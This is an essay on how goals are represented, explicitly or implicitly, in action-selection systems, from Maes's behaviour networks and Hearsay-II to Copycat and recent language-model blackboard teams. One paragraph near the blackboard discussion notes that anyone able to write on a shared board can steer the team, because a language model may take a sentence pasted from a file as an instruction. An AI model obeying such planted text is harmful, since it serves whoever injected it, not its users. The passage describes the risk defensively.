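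Maes presented this flexibility as a strength. A high threshold gives activation more time to spread, which makes the agent slower but lets it look further ahead. A high φ makes the agent more opportunistic, and a high γ makes it more goal-driven. If δ is larger than γ, the agent gives more weight to avoiding conflicts between goals than to achieving goals. The constant π affects how much past activation carries over, and therefore how readily the agent drops what it is doing.

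So part of what the agent prioritizes depends on numbers that do not refer to boards, floors or anything else it might want. The hasty robot and the patient one have the same goal list, so an engineer who read only that list would expect them to do the same thing.

These numbers were hard to set by hand because changing one affected the others. Maes therefore built a second network of nine modules to adjust the first one while it ran. One module lowers the threshold when the first network takes longer to select an action than the surroundings usually take to change. Another lowers it when activation has stopped changing and no module can act, a condition that no single module in the first network could detect.

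*Adaptive Action Selection* describes the second network as having no goals, although its introduction mentions "preset goals (in terms of performance)". Both descriptions are reasonable, since good performance is an implicit goal that Maes built into the triggers. In her tests, the first network started with random parameters and improved until the second network stopped intervening. This is weak evidence of success, since the second network's own interventions were in effect the measure of how well it had worked.

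### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Toby Tyrrell, then at the University of Edinburgh, tested the network on a much harder problem. A simulated animal had to find food and water, keep warm or cool, stay clean, avoid hazards and two kinds of predator, and get back to its den by nightfall without getting lost. It also had to find and court a mate. The score was the number of times it mated before it died.

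Tyrrell compared five ways of selecting actions, running each for about 6,600 simulated lives spread over four versions of the environment. The versions differed in how well the animal could perceive, navigate and move.

| Mechanism | How it selects an action | Average matings per life |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | All needs pass preferences down to the actions, which combine them | 8.31 |
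| Drives | The strongest need takes over and picks an action | 6.23 |
| Decision hierarchy | One option wins at each level and shuts out the others | 6.11 |
| Hydraulic model | Urges build up over time, like water in a tank | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Activation spreads among modules until one can act | 0.25 |

The hydraulic model came from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. The roboticists Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton had proposed the free-flow hierarchy, but the winning version included Tyrrell's improvements. Without those improvements, it scored zero because the animal kept moving and never stopped to eat. The scores therefore depend partly on how far each design could be repaired. Tyrrell also tried four versions of Maes's 29-module network and stopped when any further repair would have replaced its basic design.

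### Why the network did badly

Tyrrell's diagnosis is more useful than the score. It relies on a distinction from the study of animal behaviour between consummatory actions, such as eating, which satisfy a need directly, and appetitive actions, such as walking towards food, which prepare for them. In Maes's network, a goal usually gives energy to the consummatory module, which passes it back to the appetitive ones. PICK UP, for example, depended on SAND for energy.

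If the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, and is standing on some cereal with water visible a short distance away, it should eat first. But the drinking module can't act yet, so it sends activation to the module for approaching water, which sends some back, and their activation rises with every cycle. The eating module is ready to act, so it doesn't send activation to a module for approaching food and gets none back. In a simplified case with two equal goals, Tyrrell calculated that the approach module would overtake the eating module within five cycles whatever the parameter values, so the animal would walk away from its food.

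The divisions by n and m cause a second problem. If three modules can satisfy hunger, each gets only a third of the energy from that goal, so having more ways to eat makes any one of them less likely to win. A module that serves several goals is also at a disadvantage, because the program averages the energy from those goals instead of adding it up.

Tyrrell removed these divisions, which created a new problem. The module for approaching food now received energy from the modules for eating cereal, eating fruit and pouncing on prey, so the same hunger counted three times. The module for exploring also received energy from several others, but there the extra energy was justified because exploring might lead to food, water or a mate. The network couldn't treat these cases differently, because an activation level is a single number that doesn't show which goal the energy came from.

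This seems to me to be the deepest fault.

 The goal list keeps hunger and thirst apart, but the modules that act on it receive a mixture.

### Replies and repairs

Maes replied that Tyrrell had compared the mechanisms in only one environment and task. In her view, nobody can rank such mechanisms without specifying the agent and its surroundings, since a mistake that is harmless in one place may be fatal in another. This is a fair point about the ranking, but it doesn't address the diagnosis, because the loop between drinking and approaching water can arise wherever a ready action competes with preparation for a blocked one. Maes also accepted that agents with many goals and actions benefit from more structure than a flat network provides.

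Joanna Bryson reused Tyrrell's test environment in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. Dorer redesigned the network for simulated robot soccer in *Behavior Networks for Continuous Domains using Situation-Dependent Motivations*. Each of Dorer's modules keeps a separate activation for each goal and counts only the strongest path from that goal, so hunger can no longer count three times. Dorer also proved that activation can't keep building up in a loop.

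In 30 games between the two designs, the redesigned network scored an average of 7.8 goals and Maes's original scored 6.3. The original also switched between behaviours about twice as often. With graded perceptions and goals whose importance depended on the situation, the redesigned network won by an average of 10.9 to 4.2. But it had only three goals to pursue and eight modules, so these games don't show that it would have kept Tyrrell's animal alive.

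Dorer also removed the energy that comes from the situation, after finding that the players did best without it. When Dorer then set the weight of goals to zero, every activation was zero, so the program ran the first module on its list that was ready to act, and the players performed very poorly. The order of the list set the players' priorities, much as the order of steps brought the queen out early in one of Cummins's chess programs.

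Success at robot soccer may be weaker evidence for a team's action-selection method than it appears. In *When Are Behaviour Networks Well-Behaved?*, Nebel and Lierler (2004) identified conditions under which a network reaches its goals regardless of how it selects actions. In a companion paper, they showed that the networks of several robot soccer teams meet these conditions. In such cases, the available actions and their preconditions already lead towards the goal. The selection method can still affect how quickly a team reaches it, which matters when an opposing team is trying to score.

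### A central chooser without a central goal

The program that runs the modules in Maes's network, rather than any one module, chooses the next action. It rescales all the modules' activations together, applies one threshold and picks the ready module with the highest activation. This makes it a very simple central chooser. It uses only activation levels and whether each module is ready, and it would work the same way if someone replaced every goal.

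The neuroscientists Tony Prescott, Peter Redgrave and Kevin Gurney argue that vertebrates evolved a specialised mechanism for choosing between actions. An animal has many systems that could control its behaviour, such as those for feeding and fleeing, but they share one set of muscles. Something must let the most strongly supported system take over while holding back the rest. Prescott and colleagues think this is a main function of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The basal ganglia constantly inhibit the brain's movement systems, and on this account they select an action by lifting the inhibition on the systems that produce it.

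Part of their argument is about wiring. If every competing system inhibits every other one directly, n systems need n(n − 1) connections. If each system instead has one connection to a central chooser and one back, they need only 2n. For ten systems, that means 90 connections without a central chooser and 20 with one. Adding an eleventh system takes 20 more connections without the chooser but only two with it, so a central chooser makes it much easier for a new kind of behaviour to evolve.

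The saving is a reason a central chooser might evolve, but it doesn't show that the basal ganglia do all the choosing. Rats can still behave in organised ways after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, which contains most of the basal ganglia, and newborn rats select actions before their forebrains have matured. This suggests that a network in the brainstem can select actions too, so vertebrates may have more than one chooser.

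Even if the basal ganglia were the only chooser, they would not have to contain a central goal representation. If the feeding system sends a signal of 0.6 and the fleeing system sends 0.8, the basal ganglia can release fleeing because its signal is larger, without any state that specifies food or safety. Damage to the basal ganglia might make the animal hesitate or switch between behaviors too often. But to make the animal seek salt, an experimenter would have to change the systems that send the signals, or add a new one.

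## Where is the goal in a blackboard system?

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s, also had one central chooser, which ran whichever waiting action had the highest priority. People could ask it spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain that speakers pause, repeat themselves and vary their pronunciation, and that no theory of speech is accurate enough to undo all of that. The program therefore had to keep rival guesses, such as "till" and "tell", until some other kind of knowledge favoured one of them.

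It kept these guesses, called hypotheses, on a blackboard that every specialist (or knowledge source) could read. Each hypothesis had a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard had several levels, and a specialist usually read hypotheses at one level and wrote new ones at the same level or the next.

| Level | What a hypothesis describes | Main specialists that write there |
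|---|---|---|
| Segment | A short stretch of sound and the speech sounds it might be | SEG |
| Syllable | A class of similar syllables | POM |
| Word | One word | MOW, VERIFY |
| Word sequence | A few neighbouring words that might belong together | WORD-SEQ |
| Phrase | A sequence that fits the full grammar | PARSE, CONCAT |
| Database interface | A query for the collection of abstracts | SEMANT |

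Specialists were triggered by changes to the blackboard, not by calls from one another. When one specialist changed the blackboard, a monitor looked up which others were registered for that kind of change and queued a condition program for each. The condition program examined the blackboard more closely, and if it found enough for its specialist to work on, it added the specialist's action to the queue. With the action it included a list of the hypotheses that had triggered it and a rough description of what it would probably write. The scheduler then gave everything in the queue a priority, ran the top item and repeated the process.

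Other speech programs of the time had a central module with built-in rules for calling each specialist in turn. In *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System* (1976), Hayes-Roth and Lesser rejected that design. They wanted to add and remove specialists without changing the rest of the program, and they doubted that anyone could work out the right sequence of calls for every pattern of data.

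### From sound to query

Erman and colleagues describe a run on a 2.25-second spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" SEG divided the sound into segments, POM generated candidate syllables, and MOW used the syllables to look up words. MOW wrote 90 words on the blackboard, of which only four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman".

WORD-SEQ then looked for words that could stand next to each other. It proposed "are" at the start of the question (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). PARSE accepted all four as possible fragments of a sentence.

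The specialists next tried to extend these fragments. PREDICT listed 292 words that could follow "are", and VERIFY rejected 277 of them because they didn't match the sound. Of the remaining words, the surname "Reddy" rated highest and the correct word, "any", came second. The phrase "are Reddy" was rated 91 and "are any" 86, but the scheduler extended neither yet and turned to the other end of the question. There, PREDICT and VERIFY found "Feigenbaum" in front of "and Feldman", and then "by" in front of "Feigenbaum". When CONCAT added "any" to the front of that phrase, it detected that "any" was also the last word of "are any" and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

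The program kept searching. A specialist called STOP discarded several dozen phrases that were unlikely to lead to anything better. The other specialists tried a few more openings, including "are Reddy cited by any" and "are you regularly", without success. STOP then accepted the sentence, and SEMANT turned it into an instruction to narrow an earlier list of articles to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

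### What in the program aims at the right answer?

The scheduler's priority rating is the obvious candidate. According to Hayes-Roth and Lesser, an action's priority rises with the credibility of the hypotheses that triggered it and the reliability of the specialist. It also rises with the level, length and credibility of whatever the action will probably write. They give each hypothesis h a value V(h), which grows with its level, length and credibility. The progress made so far at any moment t in the utterance is

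S(t) = the largest V(h) among the hypotheses that cover t.

The program lowers an action's priority if the action will probably write something less valuable than what already covers the same stretch of sound. This keeps the program from working on isolated words where it already has a good phrase.

In the run above, the scheduler preferred "Feigenbaum" to "Reddy", despite its lower rating, because it lasted longer. To simplify, if a word's value were just its rating multiplied by its length in seconds, "Reddy" would score 85 × 0.26 = 22 and "Feigenbaum" 80 × 0.78 = 62.

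V is highest for a phrase that covers the whole utterance with maximum credibility, and Hayes-Roth and Lesser say that it measures closeness to "the desired overall goal state". So the aim is located in V, but it isn't an explicit goal, because the scheduler doesn't store a description of the finished sentence that someone could swap for another. To make Hearsay-II recognize only surnames, for example, an engineer would have to rewrite the function. In this respect, V resembles the line of code that brought the queen out in one of Cummins's chess programs.

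The formula also contains no term for what the speaker said. Credibility measures how well a hypothesis fits the sound and the other hypotheses, and the designers assumed that a better fit was more likely to be correct. This was usually true. In a test with 23 new sentences from one speaker, the program produced the wrong query for about two of them (9 per cent). In those cases it gave a high rating to a wrong interpretation and had no way to detect the error.

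Erman and colleagues also report results for a version without ranking, which ran every condition program, then every action these had produced, and repeated the cycle. It got at least one word wrong in 48 per cent of the test sentences, compared with 29 per cent when the scheduler ranked the actions, and took more than twice as long. Ranking helped, but the program still got about half the sentences right without it, so the scheduler can't be the only part that leads the program towards a correct answer. VERIFY rejects words that don't match the sound, and PARSE rejects sequences that break the grammar. Both make a correct result more likely without using any information about the priority of actions.

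STOP's halting rule is a better description of a finished job. STOP responds to a phrase that spans the whole utterance, and it ends the search when no promising rivals are left. If the program runs out of computing time first, STOP returns the highest-rated phrases it has, preferring long ones that overlap little. STOP runs only once a complete sentence exists or the program has run out of options, so it can recognise success but doesn't guide the other specialists in building the first complete sentence.

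Hearsay-II contained some explicit goals, but they were about the program's own workload. At the start of a run, a specialist called WORD-CTL wrote "goal hypotheses" on the blackboard, which set how many words MOW should propose in each stretch of time. If the search stalled, WORD-CTL changed the numbers so that MOW proposed more. An engineer could make the whole program work from left to right with a trivial change to WORD-CTL, so that it set goals only for the beginning of the utterance. In one experiment, a left-to-right search got 53 per cent of sentences wrong, compared with 33 per cent for a search that could start anywhere.

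HARPY, a speech program from the same university as Hearsay-II, compiled the grammar and the pronunciations into one network of 15,000 nodes and searched for the path that best matched the sound. On the same test sentences, it made fewer errors in meaning than Hearsay-II (5 per cent against 9) and needed about a third of the computing. Erman and colleagues attributed HARPY's better results to a wider search, better rules for the joins between words and more debugging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. They expected HARPY's single network to work poorly with more complex kinds of knowledge. The blackboard's main advantage was that it made specialists easier to add and change.

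### Putting goals on a second blackboard

Hearsay-II's scheduler considered only the immediate effect of each action. If a specialist couldn't run because information was missing, the scheduler didn't record what was missing and couldn't favour another specialist that might supply it. Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka (1982), in *Unifying Data-Directed and Goal-Directed Control*, traced this to goals that the program had but never explicitly represented. They argued that when a change on the blackboard triggers a specialist, it shows both that running the specialist may be possible and that it may be desirable "to achieve the goal implicit in the output" of that specialist.

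In the original design, a change on the blackboard triggered a specialist directly. The remedy was to have the change produce a goal first, and to add a planner that looked up which specialists could achieve it. The goals went on a second blackboard with the same layout as the first. Each goal was a request for a certain kind of hypothesis in a certain area, with a minimum degree of belief. The planner could also break a goal into subgoals at lower levels.

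Corkill and colleagues built this into a program that tracked vehicles from the signals they gave off. Its levels, from lowest to highest, were the location of a signal, the location of a group of signals, the location of a vehicle, and a vehicle's whole track. Suppose the program picks up a faint signal. It creates a goal to group that signal with others, but the action for doing so gets a low priority because the signal is weak. Elsewhere, stronger signals form a convincing piece of track, which produces a goal to extend the track. The planner works out where the next signals should be, and the faint signal is there. The planner therefore attaches the more important goal to the waiting action, whose priority rises even though the signal is no stronger.

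Hearsay-style programs could get a similar effect by writing the expected signal on the main blackboard as a hypothesis, but another specialist might then treat the expectation as real data. A separate board for goals keeps what the program is looking for apart from what it has found. Goals can also be vaguer than hypotheses, with a range of values or a "don't care" in place of an exact figure.

The test scenario had a real vehicle and a false "ghost" track close by. The real track had strong signals at both ends and weak ones in the middle, while the ghost's signals were of medium strength throughout. The program needed 54 specialist actions to find the complete correct track without subgoals, and 28 with them. Most of the reduction came from doing less work on tracks that mixed real and ghost signals. A scheduler that considers one step at a time rates joining a strong real signal to a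 medium ghost signal above joining it to a weak real one.

### How much the 54 and 28 can show

The two runs used the same architecture on the same data, so the result is good evidence that subgoals can redirect effort as Corkill and colleagues described. But both versions found the correct track, so the result shows a gain in speed, not accuracy. The count also leaves out the planner's work in creating the goals and matching them to actions.

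The scenario also suited the method, because the strong track had a faint stretch in the middle, where a higher-level expectation should help. If the ghost had produced the first convincing piece of track, the same mechanism could have raised the priority of actions that extended the ghost. Corkill and colleagues were only beginning their experiments, and planned to vary how confusing the data were, how capable the specialists were, and how much weight the scheduler gave to goals compared with data. The weighting of goals against data could matter a good deal, as it did in Maes's networks.

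The saving depended on carrying goals from the level of tracks down to the level of single signals, as well as on writing them down. If each goal had only restated what a specialist was about to produce, it would have given the scheduler no new information.

Writing the goals down also let people or other programs put goals on the board from outside, which may matter more than speed. Corkill and colleagues noted that a high-level goal would bias the program towards a particular kind of solution. An operator could presumably ask for tracks in one corner of the map without editing any specialist. The operator would still not control how the scheduler weighed that request against everything else.

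### Control decisions as entries on a board

Corkill and colleagues' scheduler still reduced its reasons to one numerical rating. Carver and Lesser (1993) explain in *A Planner for the Control of Problem-Solving Systems* that if the top-rated action fails, the program can only take the next one down, which may have scored well for the same mistaken reason. Tyrrell found much the same fault in Maes's network. Carver and Lesser report that blackboard systems had moved steadily towards explicit goals because the most important actions were hard to identify without them, especially when a goal required several steps.

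Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford University went further with BB1, which has one blackboard for the problem and another for deciding what to do next. Control specialists write their decisions on the second board as broad strategies, narrower preferences for certain actions, or rules for combining those preferences. The scheduler rates every waiting action against the entries in force and runs the best one. If that action changes the second board, the scheduler rates the next actions by different standards.

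Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, follow a BB1 program called PROTEAN as it works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein. By cycle 27, PROTEAN rated highly an action that would apply the constraints between helices 2 and 3, but it couldn't run this action because it hadn't yet positioned helix 3 relative to the reference helix. A control specialist that responds whenever a highly rated action lacks a precondition wrote a new entry on the control board, in effect "promote: helix 3 is anchored". On cycle 30, the scheduler took this entry into account and chose an action that anchored helix 3. Another specialist then switched the entry off, and on cycle 34 PROTEAN returned to the original action.

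SAND helped PICK UP in much the same way in the workshop robot, but it passed on only a number, whereas BB1's entry specified the missing condition and lapsed once that condition was true. Even the program's general preference for control actions over ordinary ones was an entry on the board, so an engineer could read many of the program's priorities there.

Most of PROTEAN's entries still prescribed activities, such as assembling one arrangement piece by piece. None of the entries Johnson and Hayes-Roth list requires the finished model to match the real protein. That aim was spread across the biochemical constraints and the specialists that applied them. Johnson and Hayes-Roth's example shows only that the mechanism works, since they didn't run PROTEAN without it. They had not yet built a companion specialist that would start from an important preference and search for actions to satisfy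 it.

### Language models around a blackboard

Since 2025, several groups have revived the design with language models as the specialists. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a team of agents that answers exam-style questions. For each question, a model generates a few suitable experts. They join a standing group that includes a planner, a critic, a cleaner that deletes useless messages, and a decider that judges whether the board holds enough for an answer. In each round, a control unit, also a language model, reads the question and the board and picks the agents to act. Each chosen agent receives the contents of the board as its prompt and writes its reply on the board. The program stops when the decider gives an answer or after four rounds.

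The team averaged 81.7 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 80.6 for the best of the other teams and 80.1 for a single model reasoning step by step, so the gain from teamwork was small. Both underlying models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the exact scores matter less than the effect of removing the control unit. When Han and Zhang removed it, each agent decided for itself whether to respond. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks they tried and fell slightly on the third, but the team used roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

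Hearsay-II lost a good deal of accuracy without its ranking, while central choice in Han and Zhang's team mostly saved money. The results probably differ because Hearsay-II's POM could only propose syllables, whereas a language model can read the whole discussion and judge whether it has something to add.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement, for answering a question using a large, disorderly collection of data files. Only the main agent receives the question. It posts requests on a blackboard, for instance for data on wildfires, without addressing any particular helper. One helper searches the web, and each of the others handles one cluster of files. Each helper decides for itself whether it can contribute. Replies go to a separate board that only the main agent reads,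 so that the helpers don't influence one another. The main agent may use or ignore the replies, and it has at most ten actions to write a program that computes the answer.

On three benchmarks, this system scored 13 to 57 per cent higher than the best alternative. (A relative gain of 13 per cent would raise a score of 40 to about 45.) The alternatives included a team in which a central agent assigned the work and therefore had to know what every helper could do.

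In Salemi and colleagues' system, one agent holds the goal, and no central component chooses which helpers respond. This is almost the reverse of Hearsay-II, which had a central chooser but no central statement of the goal. The requests on the board do the same job as the goals on Corkill and colleagues' second blackboard, but they are in ordinary English and any helper can interpret them.

### Does every agent have a copy of the goal?

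A team of language models has an explicit goal in many places if every agent's prompt contains the task, but not all teams work this way. In Salemi and colleagues' system, the helpers see requests but never the original question. In Han and Zhang's algorithm, the control unit gets the question and the agents get the board, so the question presumably reaches the agents as part of the board.

When every agent gets a copy of the task, that copy is an explicit goal for the agent that reads it. Suppose that five agents have the prompt "find the cheapest flight to Lisbon that arrives before noon". Each can check a flight against that sentence, and an engineer can replace the sentence without retraining any model. If software fills all five prompts from one stored text, the engineer only has to edit that text. But copies of the goal can come to disagree, which can't happen in a thermostat with a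 single set point. If the traveller changes noon to three o'clock halfway through, an agent's earlier plan may still include "before noon", and the other agents will read both deadlines.

Newer systems put more of the task on the board. *ARIADNE* (2026) combines a blackboard with a search through possible solutions to write programs for coding competitions. It describes blackboards as accumulating constraints along with hypotheses and partial results. A constraint such as a time limit is part of the goal, and every agent can consult it.

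A good deal stays implicit even so. If Han and Zhang's decider hasn't settled on an answer after four rounds, the program asks every agent for one and scores each answer by its total similarity to the rest:

V(aᵢ) = the sum of sim(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all the other answers aⱼ.

Suppose two agents answer 12 and a third answers 15, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Each 12 scores 1, the 15 scores 0, and the program returns 12, even if 15 is correct. The task is to find the right answer, but the formula selects the most typical one, much as Hearsay-II's ratings selected the sentence that fitted best. This difference had little effect in these tests, since voting and the decider scored almost the same.

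The limit of four rounds isn't part of the question either. Doubling it raised the team's score on a set of mathematics problems from 72.6 to 74.8 per cent and lowered it on a set of graduate-level science questions from 54.0 to 51.0. How readily the critic objects, which messages the cleaner deletes and which agents the control unit favours all depend on the role prompts and the models' training. Changing the task in every prompt would not change the round limit or any of these tendencies.

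A shared board also lets anyone who can write on it influence what the team pursues. *Beyond Self-Talk*, a 2025 survey of how language-model agents communicate, warns that blackboard systems need to control access and guard against misinformation and malicious messages. Corkill and colleagues saw it as an advantage that outsiders could place goals on the board, but their specialists accepted only goals about signals and tracks, written in a fixed format. A language model can treat any sentence on the board as an instruction, including one in a file that a helper pasted there.

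## What steers a program made of many small random processes?

Hearsay-II's scheduler always ran the waiting action with the highest priority. Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed from 1983, kept a shared store like Hearsay-II's blackboard but picked its next action by a weighted random choice. It solved analogy problems about strings of letters, such as "abc becomes abd, so what does ijk become?" Most people answer ijl, because they see the last letter of abc moving one step along the alphabet. A more literal answer is ijd.

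Codelets do all of Copycat's processing. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, compare them to ants and to the enzymes in a living cell, and write that no top-level executive directs them. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), an influential source for the wider idea, describes a mind as a society of agents that are each too simple to have a mind of their own. Minsky's society could still include represented goals, in what he called difference-engines. A difference-engine contains a description of a desired situation and agents that act to reduce the differences between it and the actual one. Copycat has a society of agents but no description of the answer it should reach.

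### Three parts and a lottery

The Workspace holds the letter strings and everything that codelets build on them. Codelets bond neighbouring letters, collect bonded letters into groups, and build bridges between letters or groups that play the same role in different strings. They also write a rule that describes how abc became abd.

The Slipnet is a network of about 60 concepts, including the letters of the alphabet, "successor", "rightmost" and "opposite". A concept gains activation when a codelet finds an instance of it in the Workspace. It passes some of its activation to its neighbours and gradually loses the rest. Each concept has a fixed "conceptual depth", which is higher for more abstract concepts. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", and "successor" is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so they influence a run for longer.

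The links in the Slipnet change length during a run. When "opposite" is active, the links between opposites shrink, so the program can more easily treat "leftmost" in one string as the counterpart of "rightmost" in another. Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a substitution a slippage.

The Coderack is the pool of codelets waiting to run. Each codelet's urgency determines its chance of running next. New codelets arrive in three ways. The program keeps adding bottom-up codelets, which look for any kind of structure. Codelets that have just run can add others to follow up on what they found. Active concepts in the Slipnet add top-down codelets, which look for instances of those concepts.

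Suppose one codelet in the pool has urgency 20 and eighty others have urgency 1 each. Hearsay-II's scheduler would run the urgent one first every time. In Copycat's lottery, it has a 20 per cent chance of running next, and the eighty weak ones share the other 80 per cent. Hofstadter and Mitchell wanted this result because many weak hints together can deserve more attention than one strong hint.

Building a structure usually takes several codelets. *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project* (Huang, 2018) describes the usual sequence. A scout proposes a structure, a second codelet tests its strength, and a third tries to build it, competing with any incompatible structure already there. The early steps take little computation, so the program can consider many structures and drop most of them. It therefore explores many possibilities at once, but explores the promising ones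 faster and further. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this a parallel terraced scan.

### How temperature changes the odds

Copycat also has a number called the temperature, which runs from 0 to 100. It is high when the Workspace contains little structure and falls as codelets build strong structures that fit together. The temperature controls how random the program's choices are, including which codelet runs next and which of two competing structures is kept.

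In Hofstadter and Mitchell's example, a codelet has to choose between two objects, one of which is twice as salient (roughly, twice as deserving of attention) as the other. At some middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose the more salient object. At a very high temperature the two are almost equally likely, and at a very low one the more salient object nearly always wins. One way to get this effect is to raise both saliences to a power k that grows as the temperature falls:

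chance of choosing A = Aᵏ / (Aᵏ + Bᵏ).

The values of k below are illustrative, not Copycat's own. A has a salience of 2 and B has a salience of 1.

| Temperature | k | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing A five times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.25 | 54% | 5% |
| Middling | 1 | 67% | 13% |
| Low | 4 | 94% | 74% |

The last column shows why a cool program tends to stay on one path while a hot one keeps changing direction. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method, also uses a temperature, but it follows a schedule fixed in advance. Copycat's temperature depends on what the codelets have built so far, so it can rise again during a run.

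### A dead end at z

*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) shows a run on a harder problem, "abc becomes abd, so what does xyz become?" Copycat's alphabet stops at z, so the program can't answer xya.

The temperature began at 100. Codelets matched a and b in abc with the same letters in abd, and built a bridge from c to z because both are rightmost in their strings. The temperature fell to 76. One codelet had proposed that y was the predecessor of z, but that proposal failed. Another proposed that z was the successor of y. By then "successor" was active in the Slipnet, which made successor relations easier to find. Codelets soon grouped both abc and xyz as strings that run forwards through the alphabet. They wrote the rule "Replace rightmost letter by successor of rightmost letter" and completed the bridges, by which point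 the temperature was almost zero.

The program then tried to apply the rule and failed, because z has no successor. The failure sent the temperature back up to 100 and strongly activated the concept of the letter z, which the program had identified as the cause. Activation spread from z to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet". At such a high temperature, codelets could easily break existing structures, and they broke the bridge between a and x.

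After several unsuccessful repairs, a codelet proposed a bridge from a to z, which matched the first letter of the alphabet with the last, and the left end of one string with the right end of the other. On most runs, this bridge never forms or quickly breaks. This time it lasted, and codelets regrouped xyz as a string that runs backwards from z. The temperature dropped to 60 and kept falling. These slippages changed the rule to "Replace leftmost letter by predecessor of leftmost letter", and the program answered wyz.

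An observer might say that Copycat gave up on one idea and went looking for a more symmetrical one. Hofstadter and Mitchell regard such descriptions as an outsider's subjective interpretation. They write that the pressures that drive a run "are not represented explicitly anywhere in the architecture", because each is spread over urgencies, activations, link lengths and the strengths of structures. Yet they also see an "overall goal-oriented quality" in the program, and attribute it to the program's built-in preference for deep concepts and coherent structures. At least four features of the program might account for that quality.

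### Urgencies and top-down codelets

A codelet's urgency is a number that specifies how soon it should run. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe urgency as a speed, to distinguish it from the priorities in Hearsay-II. Doubling the urgency of one codelet would rarely matter, since many others do similar work. Doubling the urgency of every codelet that looks for identical letters would probably change how often the program gives each answer. The program would still make analogies, just as Maes's workshop robot kept the same goal after its threshold changed.

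A top-down codelet does specify an outcome. The "successor" node, for example, posts codelets that look for two neighbouring letters, one of which follows the other in the alphabet. Such a codelet can compare this description with the letters it examines, and the Slipnet can post a codelet for "predecessor" instead without anyone rewriting the program. Finding a successor relation is therefore an explicit goal for that codelet, much like a goal on Corkill and colleagues' second blackboard.

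But this goal is small and lasts only until the codelet has run. The codelet is only a scout, so it can't build anything itself. If it examines the m and the r in mrrjjj, it will find no successor relation, however active the successor concept is. None of these codelets looks for an answer, but changing which concepts post codelets would change what the program looks for along the way, and quite possibly its answer.

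The influence of top-down codelets also shows that describing the program in terms of pressures isn't purely subjective. An engineer could hold "successor" at zero activation and count how many runs still reached the dead end at z. If the number fell, that would be good evidence that a pressure towards successor relations had affected the earlier runs, even though no single state contained it.

### Does Copycat aim at a low temperature?

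Temperature looks more like a goal for the whole program, because it depends on everything in the Workspace and usually falls during a run. But no codelet chooses an action by predicting its effect on the temperature. The temperature falls because codelets favour strong structures, and the program calculates the temperature from the strength of those structures.

The xyz run shows that temperature doesn't measure success. It was almost zero just before the program failed, because the structures fitted together very well even though they couldn't produce an answer. It then jumped to 100 before codelets had broken any of them, so it no longer measured the structures and only made the next choices more random.

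Holding the temperature high would make the program erratic, and holding it low would make the program stick to its first interpretation, but neither would change what the program treats as a good analogy. That depends on how the program calculates strength, and partly on the conceptual depths. Hofstadter and Mitchell assigned high depths to concepts such as "opposite" because they had noticed that the best insights often involved them. If an engineer gave the individual letters the highest depths instead, the program would probably prefer more literal answers, such as xyd. The preference for insightful analogies is therefore implicit in a set of numbers that the designers chose.

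According to the workshop report *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), Mitchell suggested that program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) might help a program learn the concept network, but said that it still needed a great deal of search. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a newer method, ConceptSIR, which replaces the Slipnet with a language model's prior knowledge and the codelets with executable code. It revises both its concepts and its code in response to feedback. Engineers don't have to set the depths by hand, but they can no longer change a preference by editing a depth.

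### The code that builds the answer

The last candidate is the fixed code that turns structures into an answer. In the version that Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) describe in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, a codelet writes the rule by filling in the template "Replace … by …". It finds the letter that changed and picks a description of it at random, with a bias toward salient and abstract ones. The program later translates the rule using the slippages it has made. *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* (2020) attributes the last step to "a purpose-built solver", which constructs the answer once a consistent analogy exists.

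This code comes closest to specifying what the whole program is for. It specifies that a run should end with a new string, produced by applying the translated rule to the target, but not which string that should be. If an engineer replaced the last step with one that printed a description of the groups in xyz, the same codelets could do much the same work in a program that described strings instead of making analogies. But the code isn't an explicit goal, because no codelet can read it, compare it with the Workspace or replace it. It is more like the instruction to deploy the queen in one of Cummins's chess programs.

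The template also limited Copycat to describing changes to a single letter. It could describe abc becoming abd, but not abc becoming cba. Changing its urgencies or temperature would not have removed this limit.

The program found wyz partly because of how the problem was set up. Mitchell and Hofstadter left out a link from z back to a so that the obvious approach would fail and the program would have to reinterpret the strings. With that link, the run would presumably have ended in xya when the temperature first approached zero. Copycat found the symmetry only because the designers had blocked an easier route, so someone who saw only the answer wyz might wrongly credit it with a preference for symmetry.

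### What many runs show

Copycat can give different answers to the same problem, so a single run is weak evidence of its tendencies. In 1989, it rarely answered wyz to the xyz problem. It more often replaced the last letter with d to get xyd, or left xyz unchanged because it contains no c. It also commonly answered yyz, replacing the first letter with its successor.

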